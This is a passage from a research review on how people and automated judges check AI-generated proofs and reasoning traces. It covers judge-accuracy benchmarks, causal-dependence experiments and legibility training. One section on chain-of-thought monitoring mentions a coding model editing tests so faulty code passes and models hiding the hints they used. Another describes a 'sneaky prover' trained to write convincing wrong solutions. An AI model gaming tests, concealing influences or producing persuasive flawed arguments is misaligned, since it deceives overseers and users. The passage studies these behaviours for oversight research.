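Some of the faults resemble the last step of the square-root proof. In one geometry solution, Grok 3 Mini considered an equilateral triangle and checked some numerical examples, then concluded from the symmetry of the figure that the result held for every acute triangle. This inference relies on the general claim that what holds in a few cases holds in all, which is false.

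In more than 15 solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a particular geometry problem from the 2004 Olympiad shortlist, often when the problem it was solving had nothing to do with geometry. The citations appeared where its argument seemed to have stalled. Because the citation gives these steps an explicit warrant, a reader who doesn't look it up may find them more convincing than a plain gap.

### How automated judges compare with experts

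Dekoninck and colleagues also tested models as judges on 292 proofs, 36% of which were correct. GPT-5 agreed with the human judge 89.3% of the time, and 90.8% when the team used the majority verdict from five attempts. Two human judges agree 90.4% of the time, so the team concludes that the best models judge proofs about as well as people do.

Accuracy depends on the proofs and on which model judges them. On 560 proofs of undergraduate problems, GPT-5's accuracy was 83.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell to 70.9%, from 85.4% on the main test. Models also tended to be worse at judging their own proofs; o3 correctly judged 76.9% of its own and between 84.8% and 87.8% of those by three other models.

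In *QEDBench*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion using harder material. Five models each attempted 272 problems from ten areas of university mathematics, and 48 experts with doctoral training scored the proofs. Where possible, two experts scored each proof, and a third settled disagreements. The work took more than 1,000 hours, or about 45 minutes per proof. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, judging their arguments complete apart from minor gaps in the writing.

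Seven models then scored the same proofs. The table gives the results for three of the models. The figures marked with an asterisk follow from the paper's percentages but do not appear in the paper.

| Judge | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed | Share of passed proofs that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 9%* | 17%* |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 18%* |
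| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2%* | 27%* |

Gonzalez and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3 as the judge closest to the experts in strictness because it passed almost the same share of proofs. But it passed two-fifths of the flawed proofs and failed an eighth of the sound ones, and these errors largely cancelled out in the overall pass rate. The similar pass rate is therefore little help to someone who needs to know whether a particular proof is sound.

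The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. From the figures in the table, GPT-5.2 Pro gave the right verdict on about 82% of the proofs, close to GPT-5's 83.6% on undergraduate problems in the Open Proof Corpus. But a judge that accepted every proof would have been right 68% of the time, because most of the proofs were sound. Overall accuracy therefore hides how often the judges missed errors, and even the strongest judge accepted more than a third of the flawed proofs.

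### Which faults the judges miss

The experts in QEDBench took off marks for broken logical dependencies, missing assumptions, false premises and proofs that didn't address the problem. The automated judges often gave the same proofs credit for their persuasive structure. Two of the flawed proofs show how readers can miss a missing or false premise when the prose is good. One had to cover graphs (networks of points and lines) of any size, but it assumed the graph was finite so that the argument would end. The other assumed a one-to-one correspondence it was supposed to verify, and didn't account for the requirement that the graph be connected.

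Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick tended to give higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical formatting, with correlations of about 0.17 and 0.16. Formatting can't be the main reason that judges are lenient, because these correlations explain only about 3% of the variation in scores and GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such tendency.

The judges' leniency varied by field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's average score was 0.36 above the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, the average scores from DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 were 0.14 and 0.15 below the experts'. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts accept unstated steps in standard calculations, whereas the models penalised proofs for leaving them out. These judges therefore penalised harmless omissions of premises in complex analysis and overlooked real gaps in combinatorics.

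More detailed instructions didn't fix this, and they can't give a judge the mathematical ability to recognise the faults they describe. With marking criteria that penalised advanced theorems cited without derivation, GPT-5.2 Pro's scores correlated slightly less well with the experts' (0.67 instead of 0.69). Defining the types of error did help the judge in the study by Park and colleagues, perhaps because that judge had started with only a general question, whereas the QEDBench judges had criteria for logical soundness from the start.

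*GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026) provides a smaller comparison. Five models attempted 11 graduate-level proofs in graph theory, once with the question alone and once with an instruction to reason step by step. Three experienced university teachers and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, judged every answer. For answers to the question alone, agreement (average kappa) was 0.68 between pairs of teachers and 0.50 between a teacher and GPT-4o. For the step-by-step answers, the figures were 0.61 and 0.57, so GPT-4o agreed with the teachers almost as closely as they agreed with each other.

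GPT-4o and the teachers both passed about four-fifths of the proofs by GPT-5, the strongest model. GPT-4o passed more of the weaker models' proofs than the teachers did. For example, when Mistral Large 3 was given only the question, GPT-4o passed 27% of its proofs, while the teachers passed 12% on average. There were only 11 problems, so 27% is three proofs, and one changed verdict would move that figure by about nine percentage points.

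When asked to reason step by step, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote proofs averaging 7,611 words, about 25 times as long as GPT-5's. GPT-4o, as a judge, rejected all of these proofs. The teachers passed 18% but said they had difficulty finding the core of the argument. This doesn't show that long proofs are harder to judge in general, because the proofs came from different models and GPT-5's short proofs were also much better.

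GPT-4o also misdescribed some faults. Several models invented or misstated a theorem in their proofs about cycles of even length. Two of the teachers identified this error, but GPT-4o described it as a wrong choice of method. From that description, a user trying to repair such a proof would learn that something was wrong but not which claim to check.

Finding the faulty step is harder than giving a verdict on the whole text. DeltaBench (2025) tests how well judges locate errors in long reasoning traces from models such as QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, in which people have marked the faulty sections. The best judge in the original tests had an F1 score of only about 0.4. All the judges in these studies are older than the leading models of late 2026, which are much stronger at mathematics and may well be better judges too. But the newer models also write more difficult proofs, so better judging doesn't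 guarantee fewer missed errors.

### Law, medicine and policy

All these studies concern mathematics, where one counterexample shows that a step is invalid. Law, medicine and policy have no such test. Suppose a model tells a patient, "Your first heart tracing was normal, so you are not having a heart attack." Some heart attacks don't show up on the first tracing, which is why doctors repeat the test and take blood samples. Whether the inference is reasonable depends on how common these exceptions are, what else the doctor knows and how much harm a mistake would do, so two doctors who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether to accept it.

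We should therefore expect experts in these fields to agree less often than the Olympiad judges did, especially without written rules. This would also make an automated judge harder to evaluate. If its verdict differed from an expert's, the judge could be wrong, or the case could be open to dispute. For example, lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a ruling about bicycles covers electric scooters.

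The way readers miss a bad warrant probably generalizes better to explanations outside mathematics. The students who accepted the square-root proof had checked that its last line was true, and a patient or a voter can easily make the same mistake with an explanation whose conclusion they already believe. Judges that reward an orderly proof with a missing assumption may also reward an orderly legal memo with one, perhaps more often, because nothing in the memo will clearly show that they are wrong.

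Explanations in fields such as medicine can sometimes withstand errors that would invalidate a proof. A proof fails if any necessary step fails, but a doctor may have several independent reasons for a diagnosis and can lose one without abandoning it. A reader who rejected every medical explanation with one weak step would reject a lot of good advice. They would need to know how much of the conclusion depends on that step, which they can't learn from a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect".

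The rule about trivial steps would be easier to adapt than the standard of validity. A hospital could require any explanation that rules out a dangerous condition to state the evidence, and count the explanation as incomplete if it doesn't, even if the step seems obvious to a specialist. Doctors could apply that rule consistently even if they disagreed about how strong the evidence has to be.

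## Whether the structure readers see is the one the model used

A reader who has checked every step of a model's proof knows that the theorem is true, but not how the model arrived at it. The theorem may have appeared in its training text, and the model may have written a proof to fit. The proof is valid either way, so a mathematician needn't care. But the difference matters to someone who reads a reasoning trace to find out why a model turned down a loan application, because even a good reason doesn't explain the decision if it played no part in it.

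### Why support and causal dependence come apart

Suppose a model is asked whether "(true or false) and true" is true. It writes that "true or false" is true, then that "true and true" is true, and answers "true". The argument needs both steps. But if an experimenter deletes the first step, a capable model will still give the same answer, because it can work that step out again from the question. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use a similar example to show that a step can be logically necessary and still make no difference to what the model is likely to answer.

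A sentence can also change what comes next without being a reason to believe it. After "Let me check that", a model will probably check something, but the sentence isn't evidence for the result.

Many of the explanations that users read come after the answer, so they can't have influenced it. Experiments on causal dependence therefore use the trace, which the model writes before answering.

### Deleting a step

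The simplest experiment removes a sentence and lets the model continue. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, define causal dependence this way. Let *q* be the question, and let *M* stand for the next sentence that the model writes, given whatever is in the brackets. Sentence *t* depends on an earlier sentence *c* if

*M*(*q*, sentences 1 to *t* − 1) ≉ *M*(*q*, sentences 1 to *t* − 1 without *c*)

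The sign ≉ indicates that the two results differ in meaning. An automated judge rated their similarity on a ten-point scale. Levy and colleagues counted a rating of 2 or lower as a change and 8 or higher as no change, and discarded the ratings in between. They also had the model always output its most probable next word, so that only the deletion could alter the result.

The definition excludes the sentence immediately before the target because, if an experimenter deletes the last sentence of a text, the model will write it again.

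### Masking a step

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, leave the trace as it is but stop the model from using one sentence of it. Language models draw on earlier words through a mechanism called *attention*. The researchers block all attention to sentence *i* and measure how far this changes the probabilities that the model gives to each token of a later sentence *j*:

effect of *i* on *j* = average, over the tokens of *j*, of log KL(*p* ‖ *p*′)

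Here *p* is the model's normal set of probabilities for the next token, and *p*′ is the set it produces when it can't attend to sentence *i*. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets are identical and grows as they move apart:

KL(*p* ‖ *p*′) = Σ *p*(*w*) × ln(*p*(*w*) / *p*′(*w*)), summed over every possible token *w*

For example, suppose the model would normally write "19" with probability 0.9 and "20" with probability 0.1, and masking a sentence makes both equally likely. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

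The paper applies this to a trace about how many digits the base-16 number 66666 has in binary. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first arrives at 20. But 6 is 0110 in binary, and the leading zero doesn't count, so the right answer is 19. The model decides to check its answer (sentence 12) and converts the number to decimal, which gives 419,430 (sentence 32). That number lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, so it has 19 binary digits. The model notices the conflict with its earlier answer (sentences 43 and 44), rechecks its arithmetic and finally explains that leading zeros don't count (sentence 66).

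Masking sentence 12 had an especially large effect on sentences 43 and 66. Masking sentence 32 had an especially large effect on sentence 46, where the model decides to verify the conversion, and on sentence 59, where it confirms the result. A careful reader would probably draw the same links. However, the researchers chose this single trace as an illustration and built their account around its largest effects.

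They also measured dependence by *resampling*, in which the model rewrites the rest of the trace many times, with a given sentence either kept or replaced by a different one. This can reveal effects that don't correspond to any discourse relation. In a trace about counting the digit 4 in page numbers, stating the total made the model 22 percentage points less likely to recheck part of the count later.

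Across 20 traces from one 14-billion-parameter model, masking and resampling agreed only loosely, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial, since resampling is noisy and also picks up indirect effects. They acknowledge that masking gives the model input unlike its training data. Masking scores also do not match the links that people see, since they predicted the annotated links in ReasoningFlow no better than choosing the nearest steps did.

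### Whether readers can find the step that mattered

Levy and colleagues, who define dependence by deletion, tested whether people can tell from a trace which earlier sentence a later one depends on. Their 80 participants were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree. Each answered the same 50 questions about traces in which DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B correctly solved 15 school mathematics problems.

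Every question showed the trace up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences as options. Deleting only one of the four would change the target, and participants had to find it. As a hint, they saw how the target would begin if that sentence were deleted. The best performers earned a bonus, and people spent an average of 52 seconds on each question.

Participants chose correctly 29.3% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. Neither a scientific background nor experience with AI made a measurable difference, and people who took longer did no better. Levy and colleagues call the failure universal because nobody reached 50%. That slightly overstates the result, since the highest score was 48%, which someone guessing would reach less than once in a thousand attempts.

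Pooling people's answers helped only somewhat. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same option, and that option was correct on 40% of them. The abstract of the August 2025 version gives 42%, but 42% of 25 is not a whole number, so the 40% in the body of the paper must be right. The most popular option was also correct 40% of the time when the researchers required only 30% agreement.

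Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen3's. The difference is statistically significant, but the test accounted only for variation between participants, not between questions. Each model contributed about 25 questions, so a few unusual ones could account for much of the gap. The Qwen3 score is also below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. To do reliably worse than that, participants must have been choosing by some consistent rule that led them away from the correct option.

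### What the questions measured

The paper's examples suggest that participants looked for the sentence that supports the target. Here are four of them, slightly shortened:

| Target sentence | Most popular choice | Sentence whose deletion changed the target |
|---|---|---|
| Let me calculate 25% of 16. | That leaves 16 students. | That leaves 16 students. |
| Wait, a 100% increase is doubling. | A 100% increase would double the value. | The repairs increased the value by 150%. |
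| So Charleston would be 4 times 20. | Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. | Seattle has 20 sheep. |
| Wait, is that right? | 60% of 5 dollars is 3 dollars. | Okay, let's see. |

Most people found the sentence that mattered on the question about students, where it was also the supporting sentence. On the question about doubling, they chose a sentence that makes the same point as the target.

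The calculation in the sheep question needs two facts: Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, and Seattle has 20. But the model had repeated the first fact just before the target, so deleting the earlier copy changed nothing. When either of two sentences is enough, deleting them one at a time shows no dependence on either, so an experimenter would have to delete both. Some of the "wrong" options may therefore state information that the model did use.

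In the last example, the correct option is the first sentence of the trace, "Okay, let's see", which comes 17 sentences before the target. Without it, the model went on to state the total cost instead of questioning its work, although the phrase has nothing to do with the cost of the glasses. This probably happened because the model was almost equally likely to write "Wait" or "Therefore". If their probabilities were 0.41 and 0.40, a tiny shift would reverse the choice, and the deletion test would record a complete change of meaning, while masking would record only a small effect.

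The paper's main illustration has the same problem. The target is "Each sprint is 60 meters", and one option states the same fact in a longer sentence. The correct option is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting that sentence removes no premise, but the model then starts a sentence about what to find first instead of generating the target. Nothing suggests that it has stopped treating the sprints as 60 metres long.

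Such cases may be common in this test because the targets all came from the first 20 sentences of a trace, where a model does much of its restating and planning. The study also leaves out the step immediately before the target, where dependence is usually strongest. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), which used masking, found an effect above its threshold for more than 91% of neighbouring steps. For steps at least 11 apart, the share was between 17% and 26%, depending on the model's training. Readers might find the neighbouring links easier, but this test can't show whether they do.

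The answers were still wrong, because people were asked what deletion would do and couldn't predict it. If "Okay, let's see" can determine whether a model expresses doubt about its result 17 sentences later, then a reader can't treat the trace as a record of causes. Someone who says that the model rechecked its answer *because* it had noticed something odd about the discount is guessing, even if the text reads that way.

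But the 29.3% does not measure how well people can check arguments, because the test did not ask anyone to judge an inference. A participant who chose "A 100% increase would double the value" had found a sentence that supports the target, yet the choice counted as wrong. The figure also comes from problems so easy that the models hardly needed to write the steps down. On harder problems, the content of a step may matter more and the filler less.

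### How much dependence follows the logic

*State over Tokens* (2025), by Levy, Elyoseph and two colleagues, makes the more radical argument that a trace carries the state of a computation from one word to the next, much as stored data does in a program, and that we shouldn't interpret it by what the words mean in English. If that were all a trace did, a model would depend on its earlier sentences in ways that had little to do with their logic.

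Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, provide evidence against so complete a separation. They had another language model identify, for each step, the smallest set of earlier steps from which it follows. They then compared the probabilities of each step under three conditions, in which the model saw the question and all the earlier steps, the question and only the supporting steps, or the question alone:

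- *D*₁ = KL(with all earlier steps ‖ with supporting steps only)
- *D*₂ = KL(with supporting steps only ‖ with the question alone)

The share of dependence that goes beyond the supporting steps is *D*₁ / (*D*₁ + *D*₂). For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this share averaged about 18% and 20% on two collections of mathematics problems and 26% on questions that require combining several facts. For the final answer alone, it was 3% to 5%. By this measure, when the model drew on its earlier text, it depended mostly on the steps that logically support the next one.

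The result is compatible with the low scores in the deletion test. The formula gives more weight to larger changes in probability and includes neighbouring steps, whereas the deletion test counts every change of meaning equally and leaves out neighbouring steps.

But the method favours the supporting steps. If a supporting step and another step carry the same information, the method credits only the supporting one, since *D*₁ counts only what the others add. Different models largely agreed on which steps were supporting, but this doesn't show that people would agree with them. The formula also leaves out whatever the model takes from the question or from its training. A model that remembers that whales are mammals will depend very little on any step, and readers can't tell this from a low share for *D*₁.

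Other experiments suggest that some steps have almost no effect on the answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) slightly alters the numbers in a step and calls the step "decorative" if the answer barely changes. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) replaces one category of step with text of the same length from a different problem. Accuracy hardly changes on most tests. The exception is PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles whose steps depend closely on one another, where accuracy falls by 8.8 percentage points.

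### Finding the steps that change the answer

Someone reading a long trace might be content to know which steps decided the answer. Du and colleagues measure this by the *advantage* of a step, a term from reinforcement learning:

advantage = P(same final answer, continuing after the step) − P(same final answer, continuing before it)

They estimated each probability by having the model finish the trace 50 times from that point and counting how often it gave its original answer. They call a step *consequential* if they are at least 95% confident that it changes the probability by more than 10 percentage points in either direction.

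One of their geometry traces contains two similar remarks. The first is about a possible mistake in setting up the problem, and the probability doesn't change. The second, 85 steps later, is about a possible mistake in the coordinates of point A. The model then finds a wrong sign there, and the probability rises from about 52% to 94%. A reader could hardly have told in advance which remark would matter.

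Automated judges couldn't reliably identify the consequential steps either. Du and colleagues used traces from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, in which only about 2% of the steps were consequential, and asked judges to rate each step's advantage from the text. The best judge scored a ninth of the highest score that the noise in the estimates allowed on one set of problems, and a sixth on another. The researchers then trained models for the task. The table shows how many of the steps that these models ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential. The ceiling in the table is roughly the best score possible with such noisy labels.

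| Final answer | Problems like those in training | Ceiling | New set of problems | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 55–60% | about 61% | 55–72% | about 62% |
| Correct | 8–16% | 72% | 18–29% | 56% |

The trained models did nearly as well as possible on their most confident choices when the trace's final answer was wrong, and poorly when it was right. Du and colleagues suggest that an obvious mistake may be easier to recognise than the step that led to success. Another reason they give is that, in incorrect traces, the consequential step was often the one that states the final answer, which a model can find without following the reasoning.

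The low scores for correct answers don't mean that those arguments were hard to check. A step's advantage depends on what the model would probably have written anyway, which isn't in the text. If a model makes the same invalid inference every time, that inference has no advantage, but it is the step a reader looking for flaws would need to find. The study also tested no human readers, and its largest judge had 32 billion parameters, so a leading model of late 2026 might do better.

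With reasoning switched on, the share of traces in which the model was likely to succeed from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues describe these problems as "effectively solved before the response begins", but each of the 50 continuations still included the rest of the reasoning. The result shows that the model could reliably reason its way to the answer, but not that it could have answered without that reasoning.

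### Whether traces are still useful for monitoring

Developers also read traces, or have software read them, to catch a model planning something it shouldn't. This requires much less than knowing which steps caused which. If a coding model writes that it will edit the tests so that its faulty program passes, someone should check what it did, even if deleting that sentence wouldn't have changed the model's behavior.

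The case for monitoring is strongest when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing its steps down, because any plan it has to work out must then appear in the text. Scott Emmons and colleagues made this argument in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). The school problems in the deletion test are easy enough for the model to do without written steps.

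Researchers at AI developers have made only qualified claims about monitoring a model's chain of thought. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak and co-authors from several AI companies and research institutes called such monitoring a "fragile" opportunity and recommended it as an addition to other safety measures. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study from later that year, found that most of the models it tested were fairly but not perfectly monitorable.

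Models often follow a hint in the question without mentioning it in their reasoning trace, so a trace with no suspicious sentences doesn't show that nothing improper influenced the answer. A suspicious sentence is stronger evidence that something did. OpenAI's newer models also write out fewer of the intermediate steps, so monitors may have less to read on hard tasks, where they should work best.

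## Whether making the links explicit helps readers

The simplest way to make the links in an explanation easier to see is to change its layout, for example by listing the steps separately or drawing arrows between them. Readers still can't observe which steps the model's computation used.

### Plans, subquestions and plain steps

Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 solve 27 problems, each in six formats. In the plain format, the model reasoned step by step. In *Plan-and-Solve*, it wrote a plan and carried it out; in *Least-to-Most*, it split the problem into smaller questions; and in *Buffer of Thoughts*, it filled in a stored template. The other two formats were a direct answer and a set of separately sampled solutions with a score for how much they agreed.

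The 50 participants came from courses taught by the principal investigator. In the error-finding task, each participant saw one problem in all six formats, some with a planted error. They picked the faulty step, or answered that there was no error or that they couldn't tell. Afterwards they voted for the most helpful format.

| Format | Picked the faulty step | False alarms on sound traces | Votes for most helpful |
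|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 15 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 3 |
| Plain steps | 21 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 11 |
| Several sampled solutions | 30 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 0 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 12 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 13 |
| Least-to-Most | 19 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 11 |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 12 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 7 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer plans and subquestions but check plain steps better. The first half rests on very little, since Plan-and-Solve beat plain steps by 13 votes to 11. The difference in false alarms is also weak evidence. It compares two people with five, and a gap at least that wide in the same direction would arise by chance about 18% of the time. (The count includes people who answered that they couldn't tell.)

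The results for finding the faulty step are more convincing. Readers identified it in 21 of 24 plain traces but only 12 of 24 Plan-and-Solve traces. But six formats allow 15 pairwise comparisons, and a few large gaps can arise by chance. The formats also differed in wording and length, because each came from a different prompt.

In every format, 92% to 96% of readers noticed that something was wrong with a faulty trace. The task was probably too easy to show much about how well readers notice errors. The traces averaged fewer than four steps, and readers who saw the same problem six times could compare a faulty version with a sound one. The planted errors were wrong calculations and false premises, and did not include missing steps, the fault that readers of moral explanations found hardest to notice.

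In another task, readers had to identify which step introduced an important supporting fact. Agreement between readers (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.07 for plain steps and 0.05 for Least-to-Most, barely above chance. Breaking the problem into subquestions evidently didn't show readers which steps the answer depended on.

### The same reasoning in interactive form

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of presenting the same reasoning. The analysis covers 125 students, who each judged ten explanations of school mathematics problems in a single format. The baseline is ordinary text. *iCoT* shows one step at a time beside the problem and gives each quantity its own colour, *iPoT* turns the steps into lines of pseudocode, and *iGraph* draws them as boxes joined by arrows.

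| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Average time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| iCoT | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| iPoT | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| iGraph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

All three interactive formats produced significantly more correct verdicts than ordinary text, but did not differ significantly from one another. No two formats differed significantly in time. The paper reports the same overall test statistic (13.12) for verdicts, faulty steps and times. Three different measurements would hardly ever give the same value, so at least one of these is almost certainly a misprint.

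Nine of the ten explanations each student saw were wrong, so a student who called every explanation wrong would have scored 90%, better than the average in any group. We therefore can't tell from the verdicts whether the interactive formats improved students' judgement or only made them more willing to call an explanation wrong. With one correct explanation per student, the study could hardly measure how often students rejected correct explanations. Finding the faulty step is better evidence of an improvement, because a student can't do that by objecting to everything.

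The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether structure helps, but the studies changed different things. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, a structured format added text for the reader to check, such as a plan. Zhou and colleagues rearranged the same reasoning and put the problem next to it, with a short summary of the problem's quantities. A layout may help readers when it saves them from searching for a number and hinder them when it adds material to check, though neither study tested this directly.

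The arrows themselves may not contribute much. iCoT, which has no arrows, beat ordinary text by 7.1 points on verdicts, compared with 12.1 for iGraph. For finding the faulty step, the leads were 13.2 and 19.1 points. A graph also links only the steps that are present, so it may not reveal a missing one. One of the nine planted errors was a missing step, but about 31 people per format each judged one explanation with that error, too few to show whether any format helped. Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between formats for any single type of error.

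### A tool that marks suspect steps

These layouts leave all the judging to the reader. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes ReasonDiag, a tool that also marks steps that fail its checks. A language model splits the trace into sentences, sorts them by function and identifies the premises of each claim. The tool then checks facts by searching the web. To check the logic, a model translates each claim and its premises into formulas, and a program called Z3 tests whether the claim follows.

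A fact-check and a logic check catch different errors. If a trace gives 1992 as the year the Hubble Space Telescope went into orbit and then subtracts 1992 from 2025, the subtraction follows from the stated date. Only the fact-check can catch the wrong year, which should be 1990.

Chen and colleagues note that any small leap or unstated assumption makes the logical check in Z3 fail. Aristotle's argument about Dorieus, which leaves out the fact that the Olympic prize is a crown, would therefore fail just as the whale argument would, and the reader would still have to decide which gaps matter.

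Chen and colleagues tested the tool on 13 long traces that people had labelled sentence by sentence. On average it found 80% of the errors in a trace, but about 69% of its flags were false alarms, meaning the flagged sentences were sound. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 66% of the errors, and 57% of its flags were false alarms. Nearly half of the tool's false alarms came from misjudging an earlier step and then flagging the steps that relied on it.

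The display makes it easy to work backwards from the answer. A mathematics student examining a trace of 97 steps clicked on the final answer and followed a red line back to a subtraction in which the model should have borrowed from the thousands digit but never reduced it. She found the mistake by comparing that step with the problem. Sixteen users rated the tool an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but none of them did the task with plain text for comparison, so the ratings don't show that the tool is better than careful reading. Some users also complained that the links became unreadable when many crossed.

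### Training a model to write solutions that others can check

Developers can also train the model to write more clearly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. People given 45 seconds per solution got worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

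The alternative is a game between two models. The *prover* writes solutions, and a much smaller *verifier* scores how convincing they are. The prover has two roles, which it receives through its instructions. As the *helpful prover* it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and as the *sneaky prover* it should write incorrect ones that do. Kirchner and colleagues want the game to approach two ideals:

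- *Completeness*: the helpful prover's solutions are all correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- *Soundness*: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

Each round begins by training a fresh verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, including those that provers wrote in earlier rounds. The prover then trains against that verifier. In the version that worked best, the reward depends on *V′*, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for solutions to the same problem in the same role:

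reward = *V′* if *V′* > 0 and the solution suits the role
reward = −*V′* if *V′* > 0 and the solution does not suit the role
reward = −1 if *V′* ≤ 0

Suppose a solution scores 0.6 above average. If it is correct, the helpful prover would get a reward of 0.6 for writing it, and the sneaky prover would get −0.6. If it is incorrect, the rewards are reversed. Either prover gets −1 for a solution that scores below average, whether or not it is correct, so the helpful prover can't do well by writing correct solutions that are hard for the verifier to follow.

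Over the rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as they judged the ones the model wrote before training, and the new solutions were correct much more often. They were still correct less often than those of the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*. They suspect that developers could reduce it by placing no constraints on how one model reasons and training a second to turn the result into a readable justification. But a reader of that justification would learn even less about how the first model reached its answer.

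The sneaky prover also improved. Its early solutions had several obvious mistakes, but later ones tended to have a single subtle flaw, such as turning a sentence of the problem into the wrong equation. People caught fewer of these flaws as training went on, although this result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. The training therefore also produces a model that is good at writing convincing wrong solutions, and a developer would have to prevent users from accessing the sneaky role.

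A more basic limitation of the method is that, during training, a solution counted as correct if its final answer was correct. An argument like the one about whales, with a true conclusion and a bad inference, would have counted as correct. This may seldom matter in school arithmetic, because a wrong step usually gives a wrong answer. But on questions that a model can answer from memory, the game could reward bad arguments for true conclusions if the verifier scored them highly.

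The verifier's size also mattered. The method worked when training the verifier had taken roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth as much computation as training the prover. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The experiment used models from the GPT-4 family and one set of easy problems, so it does not show whether such training would help with a long explanation by a current model.

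### Numbered steps and named warrants

A writer can also state the links outright. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport proposed a way to do this for proofs in *How to Write a Proof* (1995). Every step has a number, and the writer states which earlier steps it uses and why it follows. Here is the flawed proof about square roots in a simplified form of that style, with a column for the warrants:

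| Step | Statement | Uses | Warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every positive whole number *n* is smaller than *n* + 1. | | Adding 1 makes a number larger. |
| 2 | √*n* is smaller than √(*n* + 1). | 1 | The smaller of two positive numbers has the smaller square root. |
| 3 | The square roots keep increasing. | 2 | This is what "keep increasing" means. |
| 4 | The square roots eventually pass any number you choose. | 3 | A sequence that keeps increasing eventually passes any number. |

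The last warrant is still false now that every link has a label, but the reader no longer has to notice that step 4 needs a warrant and guess which one the writer meant. They only have to test the one in the table. An automated judge would also have a specific claim to check, whereas a judge told to look for missing premises may report them everywhere.

Lamport's proofs have levels, so a step that isn't obvious gets a numbered proof of its own. A writer who tried to prove the last warrant would fail, and might then find a sound argument for step 4:

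- 4.1. Let *M* be any positive number.
- 4.2. Some whole number *n* is larger than *M*², because there is no largest whole number.
- 4.3. √*n* is larger than *M*, by 4.2 and the warrant for step 2.

This proof of step 4 doesn't use steps 1 to 3, but someone reading the ordinary version could easily have taken those steps for the main part of the argument.

A reader who finds a step obvious can skip the levels below it. Lamport's rule was to add levels until the lowest steps were obvious, and then add one more. He describes once finding an error in a proof of a well-known theorem in John Kelley's textbook. When he reread the proof years later, he could see nothing wrong, but he found the error again within minutes of starting to rewrite it in numbered steps. This suggests that writing out the structure exposes gaps to the writer. It is less clear how much readers gain from a structure someone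 else wrote, and Lamport relied on experience, not on an experiment with readers.

A model that fills in the columns can invent a warrant as fluently as it writes the steps, or cite an irrelevant result, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the Olympiad problem. Readers should test the entries, starting with those the conclusion depends on.

The format also suits explanations outside mathematics, where warrants usually have exceptions. A column of warrants lets a reader see where an explanation relies on a warrant that holds only generally, but it doesn't show whether the case at hand is an exception.

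### What a proof assistant checks

A *proof assistant* is software that checks proofs written in a formal language. Lean, one of the most widely used, checks every finished proof with a small central program called the *kernel*. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from Lean's basic rules, the definitions and any assumptions the author has added, unless the kernel has a bug. The reader doesn't have to check the inferences inside the proof. Lean would reject the flawed step about square roots, because the author would have to prove that every increasing sequence passes every number, which is false.

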